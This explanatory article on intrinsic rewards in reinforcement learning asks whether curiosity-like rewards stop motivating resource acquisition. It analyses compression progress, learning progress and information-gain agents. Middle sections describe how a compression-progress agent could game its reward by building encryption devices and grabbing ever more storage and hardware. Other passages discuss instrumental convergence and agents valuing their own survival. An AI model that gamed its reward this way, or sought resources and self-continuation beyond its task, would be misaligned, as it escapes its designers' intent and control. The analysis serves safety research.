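# Satiable and Insatiable Intrinsic Rewards, and What They Imply for Resource Acquisition

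## Intrinsic rewards and three meanings of satiable

An intrinsic reward is one that an artificial agent computes from its own learning, predictions or options rather than from success at an assigned task. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. Engineers use intrinsic rewards mostly to make agents explore. For example, a robot with an intrinsic reward might push an unfamiliar lever just to find out what moves.

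Some intrinsic rewards run out. An agent rewarded only for learning gets nothing from a world it has finished learning, whereas an agent rewarded for control over its surroundings can keep gaining reward, since a new tool adds to what it can do. The limit on learning rewards offers some hope that a very capable, curious machine would eventually have no reason to seek more, but a reward can run out in one environment and still give the agent every reason to break into the next. People use the word "satiable" loosely enough to miss this difference.

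### How an agent uses reward

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards. A well-trained agent will therefore pass up a small reward now to reach a larger one later. Saying that such an agent "wants" something means only that its policy favours actions that lead to it.

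Usually a designer writes a reward, such as points in a game, to fit a task. This is an extrinsic reward, and it works badly when the points are rare. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player's character moves between rooms and picks up keys and torches, and the agent scores only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. An agent that starts by pressing buttons more or less at random almost never completes the long sequence of actions that earns the first point, so it has no reward to learn from.

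A designer could fill the gap by hand, with small payments for getting closer to the key. But then somebody has to work out what "closer" means in a maze, which amounts to solving the navigation problem on the agent's behalf, and Aubret and colleagues add that hand-built rewards often turn out to contain unexpected errors. An exploration bonus avoids this. It is an intrinsic reward that the designer adds to the task reward so that the agent tries unfamiliar things. The usual formula, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), is

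r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. If the bonus shrinks as the agent gets to know the game, the task reward gradually takes over. If it stays large, it keeps competing with the task.

A pupil who does mathematics homework because it is interesting is intrinsically motivated, and a classmate who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. Both motives are internal, so where a reward signal comes from is not enough to tell whether the reward is intrinsic. In the technical definition that Aubret and colleagues adopt, an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, so a key is worth the same whatever the agent has seen before. An intrinsic reward depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information is about.

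Four intrinsic rewards matter most here.

- Prediction error pays the agent for observations that its own model of the world predicted badly.
- Learning progress pays it for the improvement of its predictions over a period, so that what it already knows and what it can never learn both earn zero.
- Information gain pays it for reducing its uncertainty about which of several possible worlds it is in, measured in bits (one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds).
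- Empowerment pays it for the amount of information its actions could carry to its later observations, which is a measure of control.

Learning progress and information gain both depend on a gap between what the agent knows and what it could know, and that gap can close. Empowerment does not depend on this gap. A room with ten working switches offers more control than an empty room, even after the agent has learned exactly what each switch does.

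### The noisy TV

Prediction error, unlike learning progress, has the well-known defect that it can reward an agent indefinitely for watching something unpredictable. If an agent with this reward faces a television showing static, the error never falls because the static never becomes predictable, so the agent has no reason to look away. Researchers call any source of endless unpredictable signals a noisy TV. Aubret and colleagues report that random noise added to a three-dimensional game world attracts agents of this kind, which then sit and watch it.

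An agent rewarded for surprising observations may still seek out noise when it knows that it is noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses an imaginary machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. In play mode, it isn't told about the alarm, but the display runs, showing digits that the agent can set by pressing buttons and colours that follow a fair coin flip. The agent knows from the start that the coin is fair, so it learns nothing from the display. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises reward for surprising observations chooses the display over learning whether the alarm will ever ring, which is the only fact worth knowing.

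Learning progress is the standard remedy, because the agent's predictions of static never get any better and so earn nothing. For the question of satiability the noisy TV has another use: it shows that a reward can go on for ever without sending the agent out to acquire anything. An agent in front of one small screen is never satisfied, and it isn't going anywhere either. (A larger screen with more independent pixels would carry more surprise, so an agent that could widen its field of view might still gain by doing so.)

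### Fading, bounded, resource-satiable

A fading reward is one whose value per step falls to zero as a fixed environment becomes familiar. For example, someone who owns one shelf of detective novels and has no way of getting more enjoys each rereading less than the last, until rereading gives no pleasure.

By contrast, a stamp collector who wants one copy of each of the 200 stamps that a vanished country issued can succeed at most 200 times. This kind of reward has a bounded total, meaning that there is a limit on the total reward an agent can collect over its whole life.

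Hunger is resource-satiable, meaning that extra resources soon add almost nothing. After a decent dinner, a second one adds very little, and a billionaire's appetite is not noticeably larger than anyone else's. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the same example but warns that although hunger is cheap to satisfy, almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal to eat if there were no other way.

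A reward can have one of these properties without another. For example, it can fade even though its lifetime total is unbounded. Viteri and colleagues examine an exploration bonus for rarely seen observations. The bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of times the observation has been seen, so it is 1 for the first sighting, 1/2 for the fourth and 1/10 for the hundredth. The bonus shrinks towards zero, but the running total is about 19 after a hundred sightings, about 199 after ten thousand and about 1,999 after a million, and it keeps growing without limit. However, rewards that are never negative and have a bounded lifetime total must fade, because otherwise the total would eventually exceed the bound.

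An agent whose total reward is bounded may still need a lot of resources to get all of it. The collector may get 199 stamps for pocket money and find that the last one costs as much as a house. A reward can also be resource-satiable without having a bounded total or fading over time. Hunger comes back every day for as long as a person lives, but a daily meal costs little. However, someone who expected to live for a million years might reasonably want to own a farm.

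The term "resource-satiable" comes from writing about advanced AI and policy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply it to values that a very rich society could satisfy almost completely with a tiny share of its income. A sharper version appears in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems so that additional money and computing power matter less and less to them. In its running example the value of *w* dollars is

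u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The first $100 provides 63 per cent of the maximum possible value, and $500 provides more than 99 per cent, so gaining the rest of the universe would add less than one per cent. An agent with this function would prefer a 51 per cent chance of about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe.

What counts as "soon" depends on scale. Forethought also considers a function with the same shape, stretched ten thousand times, for which the $394 becomes $3.94 million. Diminishing returns alone are also not enough. If each doubling of an agent's resources adds the same amount to its reward, returns diminish because each doubling takes twice as many resources as the one before. But the fiftieth doubling still adds as much reward as the first, so the agent never reaches a point where more resources are pointless.

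If the bored reader gets some money, she can buy new novels, and her pleasure returns at full strength. Her reward had faded only for the books on one shelf, and resources let her get others. So a fading reward need not be resource-satiable. If anything, she has a stronger reason to visit the bookshop than a reader who is still on page ten. The same is true of a machine that has learned everything its laboratory can teach it. A telescope would give it new observations, and a faster processor might let it find patterns in its old records that it had missed. The definition of fading assumes a fixed environment, but acquiring things is one of the main ways an agent can change its environment.

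### Discounting

Most reinforcement-learning agents discount rewards, giving each one less weight the later it arrives. The designer picks a discount factor a little below 1, say 0.99, and the algorithm multiplies each reward by that factor once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37.

Discounting makes nearly every total finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 100, but the agent can still be insatiable, because doubling the reward per step raises the sum to 200. Saying that a reward has a bounded total is therefore informative only if the total is undiscounted. Viteri and colleagues show how much the result depends on how rewards are added up. With the square-root bonus on the alarm machine, every policy has an infinite undiscounted total and a long-run average of zero per step, so neither measure can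 rank the policies, although those that skip inspection collect more reward over any run of 64 steps or more.

Discounting can make slow projects unattractive. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step and could permanently double its income by building a better sensor, but would earn nothing while building it. If building takes 50 steps, the plan is worth about 121, compared with 100 for staying put, so the agent should build. If it takes 100 steps, the plan is worth only about 73, so the agent should not. The agent holds back in the second case only because it discounts later income, and it would build the sensor if it could do so quickly enough.

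### Resources as an end and as a means

An agent can favour acquiring a thing for its own sake or for instrumental reasons, because the thing helps with something further. Forethought notes that under its own proposal, an AI whose choices depend heavily on money need not care about money as such, and its final aim could be knowledge or paperclips. The word "intrinsic" can cause confusion here because philosophers use it for whatever an agent values for its own sake. An agent with an intrinsic reward for information may have a purely instrumental motive for owning telescopes.

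An instrumental motive lasts only as long as its object serves the aim behind it. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of theories of animal and human behaviour, treats thirst this way. Drinking ends thirst, but the objective that the water served, which on this account is to keep moving and exploring, persists and produces the next need. A want that can be satisfied can therefore serve an aim that is never completed.

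In *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) connect empowerment to the human desire for money, status and strength, noting that a person with many resources can do more than a poor one. An agent rewarded for empowerment gets reward from being able to point its telescope, even if it never does, while an agent rewarded for learning has to look through the telescope to get any reward from it.

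A much-discussed worry about advanced AI starts from the fact that resources are useful for many aims. Energy and computing power, for example, help with curing a disease, winning at chess or counting grains of sand. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. Other considerations can outweigh these reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that more resources could acquire instrumental value for a system with no final interest in them, depending on the system and its operating constraints. The argument might also apply to curiosity, and the fact that a curiosity reward fades in a familiar room is not enough to rule this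 out.

### Three questions for any intrinsic reward

We can test whether a reward fades by looking at what happens to it once the agent has learned its world. If we also add up the reward the agent collected along the way, we can test whether the total is bounded.

The reward may change differently depending on whether the agent gains compute, sensors or actuators (the motors, arms or network connections through which it acts). Extra compute could help an agent learn the same world sooner without giving it anything more to learn, while a new sensor could give it more to learn about a world it had finished learning.

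An agent that receives zero reward will not necessarily stop acting. If every available action earns nothing, the agent is indifferent between resting and roaming. If there is even a small chance of reward elsewhere, it will prefer to roam unless roaming is penalized.

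## Learning progress: Schmidhuber's compression agent and a robot that gets bored

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on agents that earn reward when their model of the world improves. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) measures this improvement in bits. The agent keeps a record of everything it observes and earns reward whenever it finds a shorter way to write that record. Schmidhuber calls this reward compression progress.

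Compression can measure learning because a good explanation shortens the record of what it explains. Someone recording falling apples could list the position of every apple at every moment. If they know Newton's law of gravity, they need only note where each apple started and any small departures from the law. Einstein's general relativity shortens the record further because it accounts for some of those departures.

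### How the agent earns its reward

The agent works in four steps:

1. It stores its whole history of actions and observations and never throws any of it away.
2. A compressor, such as a neural network that predicts some parts of the record from others, looks for regularities that would shorten it.
3. When the compressor improves, the agent gets a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
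4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm works out which actions will lead to more savings later.

Storing everything may be feasible. Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, which is comparable to a film at reasonable resolution.

Suppose the agent watches a lamp that switches between on and off at every step, and records each state as one bit. After 1,000 steps the record is 1,000 bits long. If the compressor finds the pattern, it can replace the record with a program of perhaps 50 bits that prints "on, off" 500 times, and the agent gets a reward of 950. Watching for another 1,000 steps will bring almost no reward, because the program already predicts what the lamp will do.

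In symbols, the reward at time *t* + 1 is

r(t+1) = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where *h* is the history up to that time and C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor *p* needs to encode it. Both compressors have to encode the same history. If the old one had to encode only the shorter history from before the latest observation, every new observation would count against the agent, and it would do best to switch off its camera.

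Schmidhuber uses the same idea as a theory of taste. Data are beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe them briefly, and they are interesting while the description is getting shorter. For data *D* and an observer *O* at time *t*, he writes

I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t

where *B* is beauty, which rises as the number of bits falls, and *I* is interestingness. The symbol ∂/∂t stands for the rate of change over time, so interestingness is the steepness of the learning curve. On this account the lamp's pattern becomes more beautiful when the agent works it out and stays that way, but it is interesting only during the working out.

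### Boredom

Schmidhuber gives two extreme examples of boring data. In the first, an agent with a camera never leaves a dark room. It sees the same black image at every step, so it soon finds a very short description of its history that it cannot improve. The second is a screen of white noise, or "noisy TV", which has no shorter description for the agent to find. In both cases the new compressor does no better than the old one, so the reward is zero. An agent rewarded for having a compressible history, rather than for improving its compression, would stay in the dark room.

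In this literature, an agent is bored with an activity when the activity no longer yields learning reward. The agent's policy then stops favouring that activity and turns to another, which need not involve any unpleasant feeling. The agent may also leave something it could still learn, if learning it would take more effort than learning something else. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, gives the example of choosing a song. A listener who has just heard one song ten times in a row should pick another, but not one whose rhythm and tonality are so strange that it sounds like noise. A slightly unfamiliar song is best, and it too will become boring in time.

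An agent cannot be certain that a screen is showing noise, because the screen might be showing a pattern that would take another week to find. The agent therefore has to judge from its progress so far when to give up. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study when that judgement is justified. They prove that the progress an agent should expect depends exponentially on how recently it made its last breakthrough, and their experiments on three kinds of general-purpose computation support the theory. The size of the effect depends on which patterns the agent assumes are likely. A long spell without progress can still be a good reason to give up, even though the agent will sometimes do so just before a discovery.

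An agent can get bored with each thing it learns without getting bored with learning. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) describes a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new, easily learned geometric pattern, and every blue box holds white noise. The agent quickly loses interest in any red box it has opened, but learns that its best policy is to open the next one. If there are fifty red boxes, the reward fades after the fiftieth, and the agent is then in the same position as the reader who has finished her shelf of novels.

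A longer life would help as well. The agent's aim in Schmidhuber's papers is to maximise the sum of its rewards from now until its death, and he points out that this takes into account the possibility of extending its life by suitable actions. In the 2010 paper, Schmidhuber also advises against discounting later rewards, which he regards as a distortion. For an agent of this kind, survival is valuable as long as it expects to find something else to learn. (For some other learning rewards there are proofs that the total is bounded, however long the agent lives.)

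### The Playground Experiment

A small robot would struggle to re-encode its whole history every time it learned something. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) designed an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity that used a simpler measure, the fall in the robot's prediction errors.

A robot that only compares its latest prediction error with the one before can earn reward without learning anything, by switching from an activity that is hard to predict to one that is easy. For example, it could watch a toy bounce unpredictably and then turn to face a wall. Its error would drop sharply, and it could go back to the toy and repeat this. To prevent this, the algorithm compares errors only within the same kind of situation.

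The robot has to discover the kinds of situation for itself. It begins by treating all its experience as a single region. When a region holds too many examples, the algorithm splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors. The robot averages roughly the last 25 errors in a region and compares the result with the same average from 15 predictions earlier. If the average error has dropped from 0.40 to 0.30, for example, the learning progress there is 0.10.

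Before each action, the robot lists possible actions, finds the region each belongs to and picks the action whose region has recently shown the most progress. It also acts at random, typically 35 per cent of the time, which lets it detect when a neglected activity has become learnable.

Oudeyer and his colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could emit sounds and shared a room with a toy. Some pitches made the toy move randomly. Others made it jump to the robot, so its distance from the robot was always close to zero. A third range made it stand still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it. Once it could predict the result almost perfectly, it moved on to the harder case of the stationary toy. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move randomly.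 Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

The Playground Experiment used a real robot, a Sony AIBO, which looks like a small dog. The researchers put it on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, bash or only see. It could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, or crouch and bite, and it could vary each movement, for instance by changing the strength and angle of the bash. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something in front of it was swinging. The robot started without the information that biting works only on an object within reach, or that it had to look at a toy to detect that its bash had made the toy swing.

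In one run, the robot began by acting at random and rarely bit or bashed anything successfully. It then spent a while just turning its head. Next it tried biting in every direction, regardless of where the toys were, and then bashing in the same way. It went back to looking, but now concentrated on the area around one toy, learning how the toy moved in and out of view. After that, it started biting the toy that could be bitten, and often succeeded. Towards the end, it concentrated on bashing the other toy. It received no reward for biting or bashing as such.

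An experiment on the real robot took nearly a day. To get more runs, the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions and their results, trained a model of the playground on this data and ran the algorithm 200 times in the simulation. The full sequence, with looking first and clumsy versions of biting and bashing before successful ones, appeared in 34 per cent of the runs. Biting came before bashing in a large majority of them. The robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run, and one of regular successful bashing in 78 per cent.

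The robot tended to follow this order, but in one unusual run it concentrated on successful bashing first. The tendency makes sense given the difficulty of the activities. Looking has two adjustable settings, biting has three and bashing has four, and a robot that follows its own learning progress will tend to begin where its errors fall soonest.

The experiment shows that boredom can move a physical robot from one activity to the next without a preset schedule. It provides much less evidence about satiation. The algorithm always chooses the activity with the most learning progress, however small, so the robot would have kept moving after learning everything on the mat. The robot also had no way to acquire anything. Oudeyer and his colleagues had it consider only the reward from its next action, to keep the results easy to interpret, and the toys returned to rest after each action. A robot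 like this cannot give up reward now to get better toys later. An agent with Schmidhuber's long-term objective could, because a capable learner would predict that its current toys would soon become boring.

### Do people follow their learning progress?

Schmidhuber proposed testing his theory on people. Experimenters would show them sequences of events with hidden patterns and ask how rewarding they found the experience as their predictions improved. If the theory is right, the reward should be greatest when predictions are improving fastest and vanish once they are perfect or have stopped improving.

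In a related experiment, Ten and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among several learning activities, ranging from easy to impossible to learn. The researchers compared mathematical models of what drove the choices, and the models that included learning progress fitted best. People also used how often they answered correctly to avoid activities that were too easy.

This is good evidence that people monitor their own progress and use it to decide what to practise. But choosing an activity is different from enjoying it, so the study does not show whether the pleasure falls to zero when learning stops. A New Atlantis blog report (2009) on a talk Schmidhuber gave that October raises a doubt about this. Fractal patterns may be part of why people like Jackson Pollock's paintings, but people admire the painting itself, not the short equations that would compress it.

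### Manufactured discoveries

Schmidhuber gave the talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was in the audience and later described it in a 2016 talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber offered compression progress as a goal that would be safe to give a very powerful AI, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky objected during the questions that science was a poor way to maximise this goal. He said the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key.

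Suppose the device encrypts a string of a billion ones with a 128-bit key, and the agent stores the output, which looks like a billion random bits. The agent cannot compress it, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys and trying them all would take far too long. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the record with the key, a short decryption program and a note that the message was a billion ones. This saves almost a billion bits, so the formula gives the agent a correspondingly large reward, even though it has learned only a number that the device made up.

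Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in the same year. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010), a two-page conference paper, describes it. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that turns a short random number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. In Rayhawk's version, a seed of *n* bits produces 2^n bits, so a 40-bit seed produces about 1.1 trillion bits, which fill 137 gigabytes. An agent that then looks up the seed can replace the whole sequence with those 40 bits and the short generator program, and each bit added to the seed doubles the saving.

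Either trick works again with a new key or seed, and the second reward is as large as the first. The agent does not get bored, because each new stream is data it cannot yet compress. Even if it knows that the unencrypted data is all ones, it cannot compress the stream until it has the key.

The agent is following the rules exactly, because Schmidhuber wants agents to create regular data as well as find it, and he counts artists as an example. He also describes a discovery as an unusually large breakthrough in compression, and by that standard each key is a major discovery. The claim that compression progress rewards only real discovery is therefore false in the ordinary sense of the word, unless we define discovery as compression progress. The number of bits saved depends on how much data a regularity covers, so an agent that can produce data can make that number as large as its equipment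 allows.

Looks points out that the trick fails if the agent ignores running time when it measures compression. The agent could then use a compressor that tries every possible seed and keeps the one that matches the beginning of the sequence. This program is short, so the agent would already have a short description of the sequence, and learning the seed would not shorten it.

Schmidhuber's papers also offer a measure that accounts for time by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that halving the running time lowers the total by one bit. Looks calculates that under such a measure the seed would still save very little, about log *n* bits, or roughly five bits for a 40-bit seed. But this assumes that the agent can run a program that tries every seed, and compression progress is meant for agents with too little computing power for such a search. In the 2010 paper,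 Schmidhuber requires a practical compressor to keep up with new data using a fixed number of instructions per second. For an agent with that kind of compressor, the encrypted stream takes up a billion bits until the key arrives.

### Why more hardware pays

The saving from one round with the device is roughly the length of the stream, so an agent with twice the storage can earn twice as much per round. A faster processor lets it encrypt, decode and compare compressors more quickly, so it can fit more rounds into an hour. Extra computing power might also let it guess some keys early and spoil the trick, but longer keys easily prevent this, because each added bit doubles the number of guesses needed.

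Requiring the agent to store everything increases its need for storage. Once it has the key, it could in principle delete the encrypted stream and reuse the space, but Schmidhuber's agent keeps the raw data, so every round uses up storage permanently. Schmidhuber accepts in the 2010 paper that the storage needed grows without bound, but he does not consider this a fundamental obstacle because he expects storage to become cheap. That may be fair for a robot recording its surroundings, but an agent running an encryption device would fill any disk we gave it.

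The agent's sensors also limit its reward. Better compression of an observation cannot save more bits than the observation first took to store, so as long as the agent can store data uncompressed, its average reward cannot exceed the rate at which data arrive. In familiar surroundings its reward is far lower, because it already compresses new observations well and has little room to improve. The encryption device brings its reward close to the limit. Schmidhuber puts the human data rate at 100,000 bits per second, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^14 bits over a lifetime of about three billion seconds. Doubling either the data rate or the agent's lifespan would double this limit.

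So compression progress fades in a fixed environment, but it is not resource-satiable for an agent that can build things, because each additional disk, processor or camera can add about as much reward as the last. The agent needs enough skill to build the device and enough foresight to wait for the key, both of which the AIBO on its play mat lacked.

### Possible repairs

Looks suggests weighting data differently, so that compressing the output of a random number generator would earn nothing, while compressing books or pictures of human faces would earn the usual reward. He considers this less elegant but perhaps more practical, and it fits the fact that people care far more about faces than about most other patterns.

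Weights would stop the simplest version of the trick, but somebody has to choose them, and a capable agent could look for whatever they fail to exclude. If faces earn reward, the device could encrypt a million copies of the same portrait. Once the agent had the key, it could compress the data far more, and it would be rewarded because the data count as pictures of faces. A designer could add a rule against repeated pictures, but then the agent could use portraits that differ in one pixel.

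Looks's other caveat concerns impatience. A standard reinforcement-learning agent has a constant discount factor, but people and many animals seem to discount more steeply at first, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 + t) for a delay of *t*. This hyperbolic discounting makes preferences change as a reward gets closer. Suppose a reader can get 5 units of pleasure by turning to the last page of a mystery now, or 8 units by reading on and reaching the solution in two days. The 8 units are now worth 8/3 (about 2.7), so the reader looks at the last page. Ten days earlier, the 5 units would have been worth 5/11 (about 0.45) and the 8 units 8/13 (about 0.62), so the reader would have planned to wait.

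Looks calls this premature satiation, and he suggests that people prefer experiences that limit how fast they can use up the reward. This applies to people rather than to most machines, because an agent with a constant discount factor does not change its mind in this way. Such a preference also would not stop the encryption trick, because a device that released its keys on a fixed schedule would limit the rate of consumption.

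Neither Looks nor Yudkowsky reports a reply from Schmidhuber, though Looks thanks both Schmidhuber and Rayhawk for discussing the paper with him. Schmidhuber's papers contain something close to a partial answer. He presents curiosity mainly as a way to earn external rewards, assuming that understanding the past makes future tasks easier to solve, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm. On that view, the trick would matter less if the agent cared enough about its task.

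However, his example of combining the two rewards is to add them, which is a problem when one is much larger than the other. If the device earns a billion bits per second and finishing a task earns one point, a designer would have to multiply the curiosity reward by less than a billionth to make the task worth more than one second of encryption. A real discovery that saved a thousand bits would then be worth less than a millionth of a point, which is too little to make the agent explore.

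## Limits on total learning reward: the knowledge-seeking agent and the fixed test set

An agent with an encryption device can keep earning compression progress for as long as it has disk space. Two other learning rewards have a limited total, and each limit can be proved in a few lines. The first is given to an idealised agent that starts with a list of every world it might be in and earns reward for narrowing the list down. The second is based on an agent's predictions on a fixed test that it never sees.

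### The knowledge-seeking agent

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent with no teacher and no assigned task, whose only goal is to explore its whole world. This early version earned reward for observations it could not predict. That works if nothing happens by chance, because every surprise tells the agent something about the world. When some events are random, the noise distracts the agent from working out which world it is in, as Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

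*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) rewards the agent for information gain instead. The agent begins with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each, called its prior. A world is a complete rule that gives the chance of each observation after any series of actions. The paper concentrates on a list of every world that a computer program could simulate, including worlds with randomness in them. Simpler worlds start with higher probabilities. In the standard version, a world whose shortest program is *K* bits long gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

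After every observation, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each world's probability by the chance that this world gave to what just happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Its reward is the distance its beliefs have moved. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, write this as

IG = Σ w(ν | after) · log [ w(ν | after) / w(ν | before) ]

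where the sum runs over all the possible worlds ν, and w(ν | after) is the probability of world ν after the observation. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits.

Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, and a lamp works in only two of them. The agent presses the switch and the lamp comes on. Two worlds remain, each with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the agent gains 2 × 1/2 × log₂ 2, which is one bit. If another test separates the last two worlds, the agent gains one more bit and can earn no more after that.

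The agent plans ahead, so it will cross an empty corridor to reach a laboratory where it expects to learn something. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) shows how to plan this way in a general class of environments. The agent should value each action by the information it expects to gain immediately plus the information it expects to gain later from the resulting situation. The computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

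### Why the total has a ceiling

The agent with four possible worlds could earn two bits in its whole life. Two bits is also the entropy of its prior, which is the average number of bits needed to specify which world is the real one. In symbols, the entropy is

H(w) = Σ w(ν) · log₂ [ 1 / w(ν) ]

The expected total can never exceed this number. The first step in proving it is a result that Sun and colleagues derive, which is that information gains add up in expectation. The sum of all the gains the agent expects over its life equals the single gain it would expect from jumping straight from its prior to its final beliefs. If *h* stands for everything the agent will have done and seen by the end, this gives

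expected total = Σ w(ν) · E_ν( log₂ [ w(ν | h) / w(ν) ] )

where E_ν is the average over the histories that world ν would produce. The final probability w(ν | h) cannot be more than 1, so replacing it with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger. The result is H(w).

The ceiling does not depend on how long the agent lives or which actions it takes. The agent also cannot exceed the ceiling by using an encryption device. If the device draws its keys at random, the keys are noise, and the agent learns nothing from them about which world it is in. If a program generates the keys from an unknown seed, each seed corresponds to a different world on the agent's original list, so the entropy already includes uncertainty about the seed.

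However, the ceiling applies only to the total reward the agent expects, and the total it actually earns can be higher. Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely, so the entropy is one bit. Misleading evidence moves its beliefs to 90 and 10 per cent, which earns it about 0.53 bits. More evidence then moves them back to 50 and 50, which earns it about 0.74 bits. The agent has earned 1.27 bits in total, more than the entropy, even though its beliefs are the same as at the start. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of an agent learning the odds of three outcomes from 1,000 samples. The sum of the separate gains kept growing, while the distance between the agent's current beliefs and its prior went up and down.

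The agent cannot exploit this, because it cannot expect in advance to be misled. It can only turn out to have more to learn than it thought. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of one world has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but it would receive about 6.6 bits if it discovered that it was in the other. The expected total in any particular world is still limited to the entropy divided by that world's prior probability, because the ceiling applies to the average over worlds, weighted by their priors. For the unlikely world in this example, the limit is about 8.1 bits. Cohen and colleagues use the same division in their proof.

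Cohen and colleagues apply it to an agent called Inq, which also has an ordinary task reward. Inq sometimes explores to gain information, and is more likely to do so the more information it expects to gain. Otherwise it pursues its task. They prove that, with probability 1, Inq's chance of exploring falls to zero, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. Inq therefore eventually pursues its task almost all the time, which is what engineers usually want from an exploration bonus.

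### When the entropy is infinite

Finite entropy is an assumption, and for the list of all computable worlds it holds only if the weights are chosen to make it hold. The standard weights of 2^(−K) give infinite entropy. Complicated worlds have tiny probabilities, but there are so many of them, and each takes so many bits to specify, that the entropy sum diverges.

Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using weights of 2^(−K(1+ε)), where ε is any number above zero. If ε is 0.01, a world with a 1,000-bit program gets about a thousandth of its former weight before rescaling, and one with a 100-bit program gets half. They say they chose these weights to make the analysis easier, but this small change also determines whether the agent's expected lifetime reward has a ceiling.

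Even uncertainty about the bias of a single coin can give an agent infinite entropy. Sun and colleagues consider an agent that initially treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The information it expects from *T* flips grows with the logarithm of *T*, without limit, because there are infinitely many possible biases and more flips always let it estimate the bias more precisely. By a standard approximation, the expected information is about 2.7 bits after 100 flips, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million.

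The agent learns less from each flip of this coin than from the one before, so the reward per flip shrinks, but the total reward has no upper limit. Every hundredfold increase in the number of flips adds another 3.3 bits. An agent that has already flipped the coin a million times should value a further 99 million flips exactly as much as it valued going from 100 flips to 10,000.

Discounting usually makes the total finite again, but Sun and colleagues construct a case in which it does not. In an endless row of slot machines, the later machines have more possible outcomes, so there is more to learn from them. More machines can be played at each step, and the available information grows faster than any discount can offset. They conclude that a meaningful total requires a limit on the information the environment contains, or on how fast that information grows.

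A finite life also limits the total, even if the environment's entropy is infinite. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several intrinsic rewards, expresses the knowledge-seeking agent's objective as the mutual information between its future observations and the unknown environment, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either, so the environment's entropy limits the total the agent can learn, and the entropy of its observations limits how much it can learn per step. For example, a sensor with 256 possible readings can deliver at most eight bits per step.

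If an agent's prior has infinite entropy, the only limit on its total learning is its maximum learning speed multiplied by its lifespan. Better sensors raise that speed and staying in operation lengthens the lifespan, so both may be worth pursuing at any age.

### Noise, traps and the off switch

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information. A formula in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of such agents, shows why. The information an agent expects from an action equals the average disagreement between each possible world's prediction and the agent's own prediction, which blends them all. If every world the agent still considers possible gives a coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, these predictions all agree, so the agent expects to learn nothing from flipping it.

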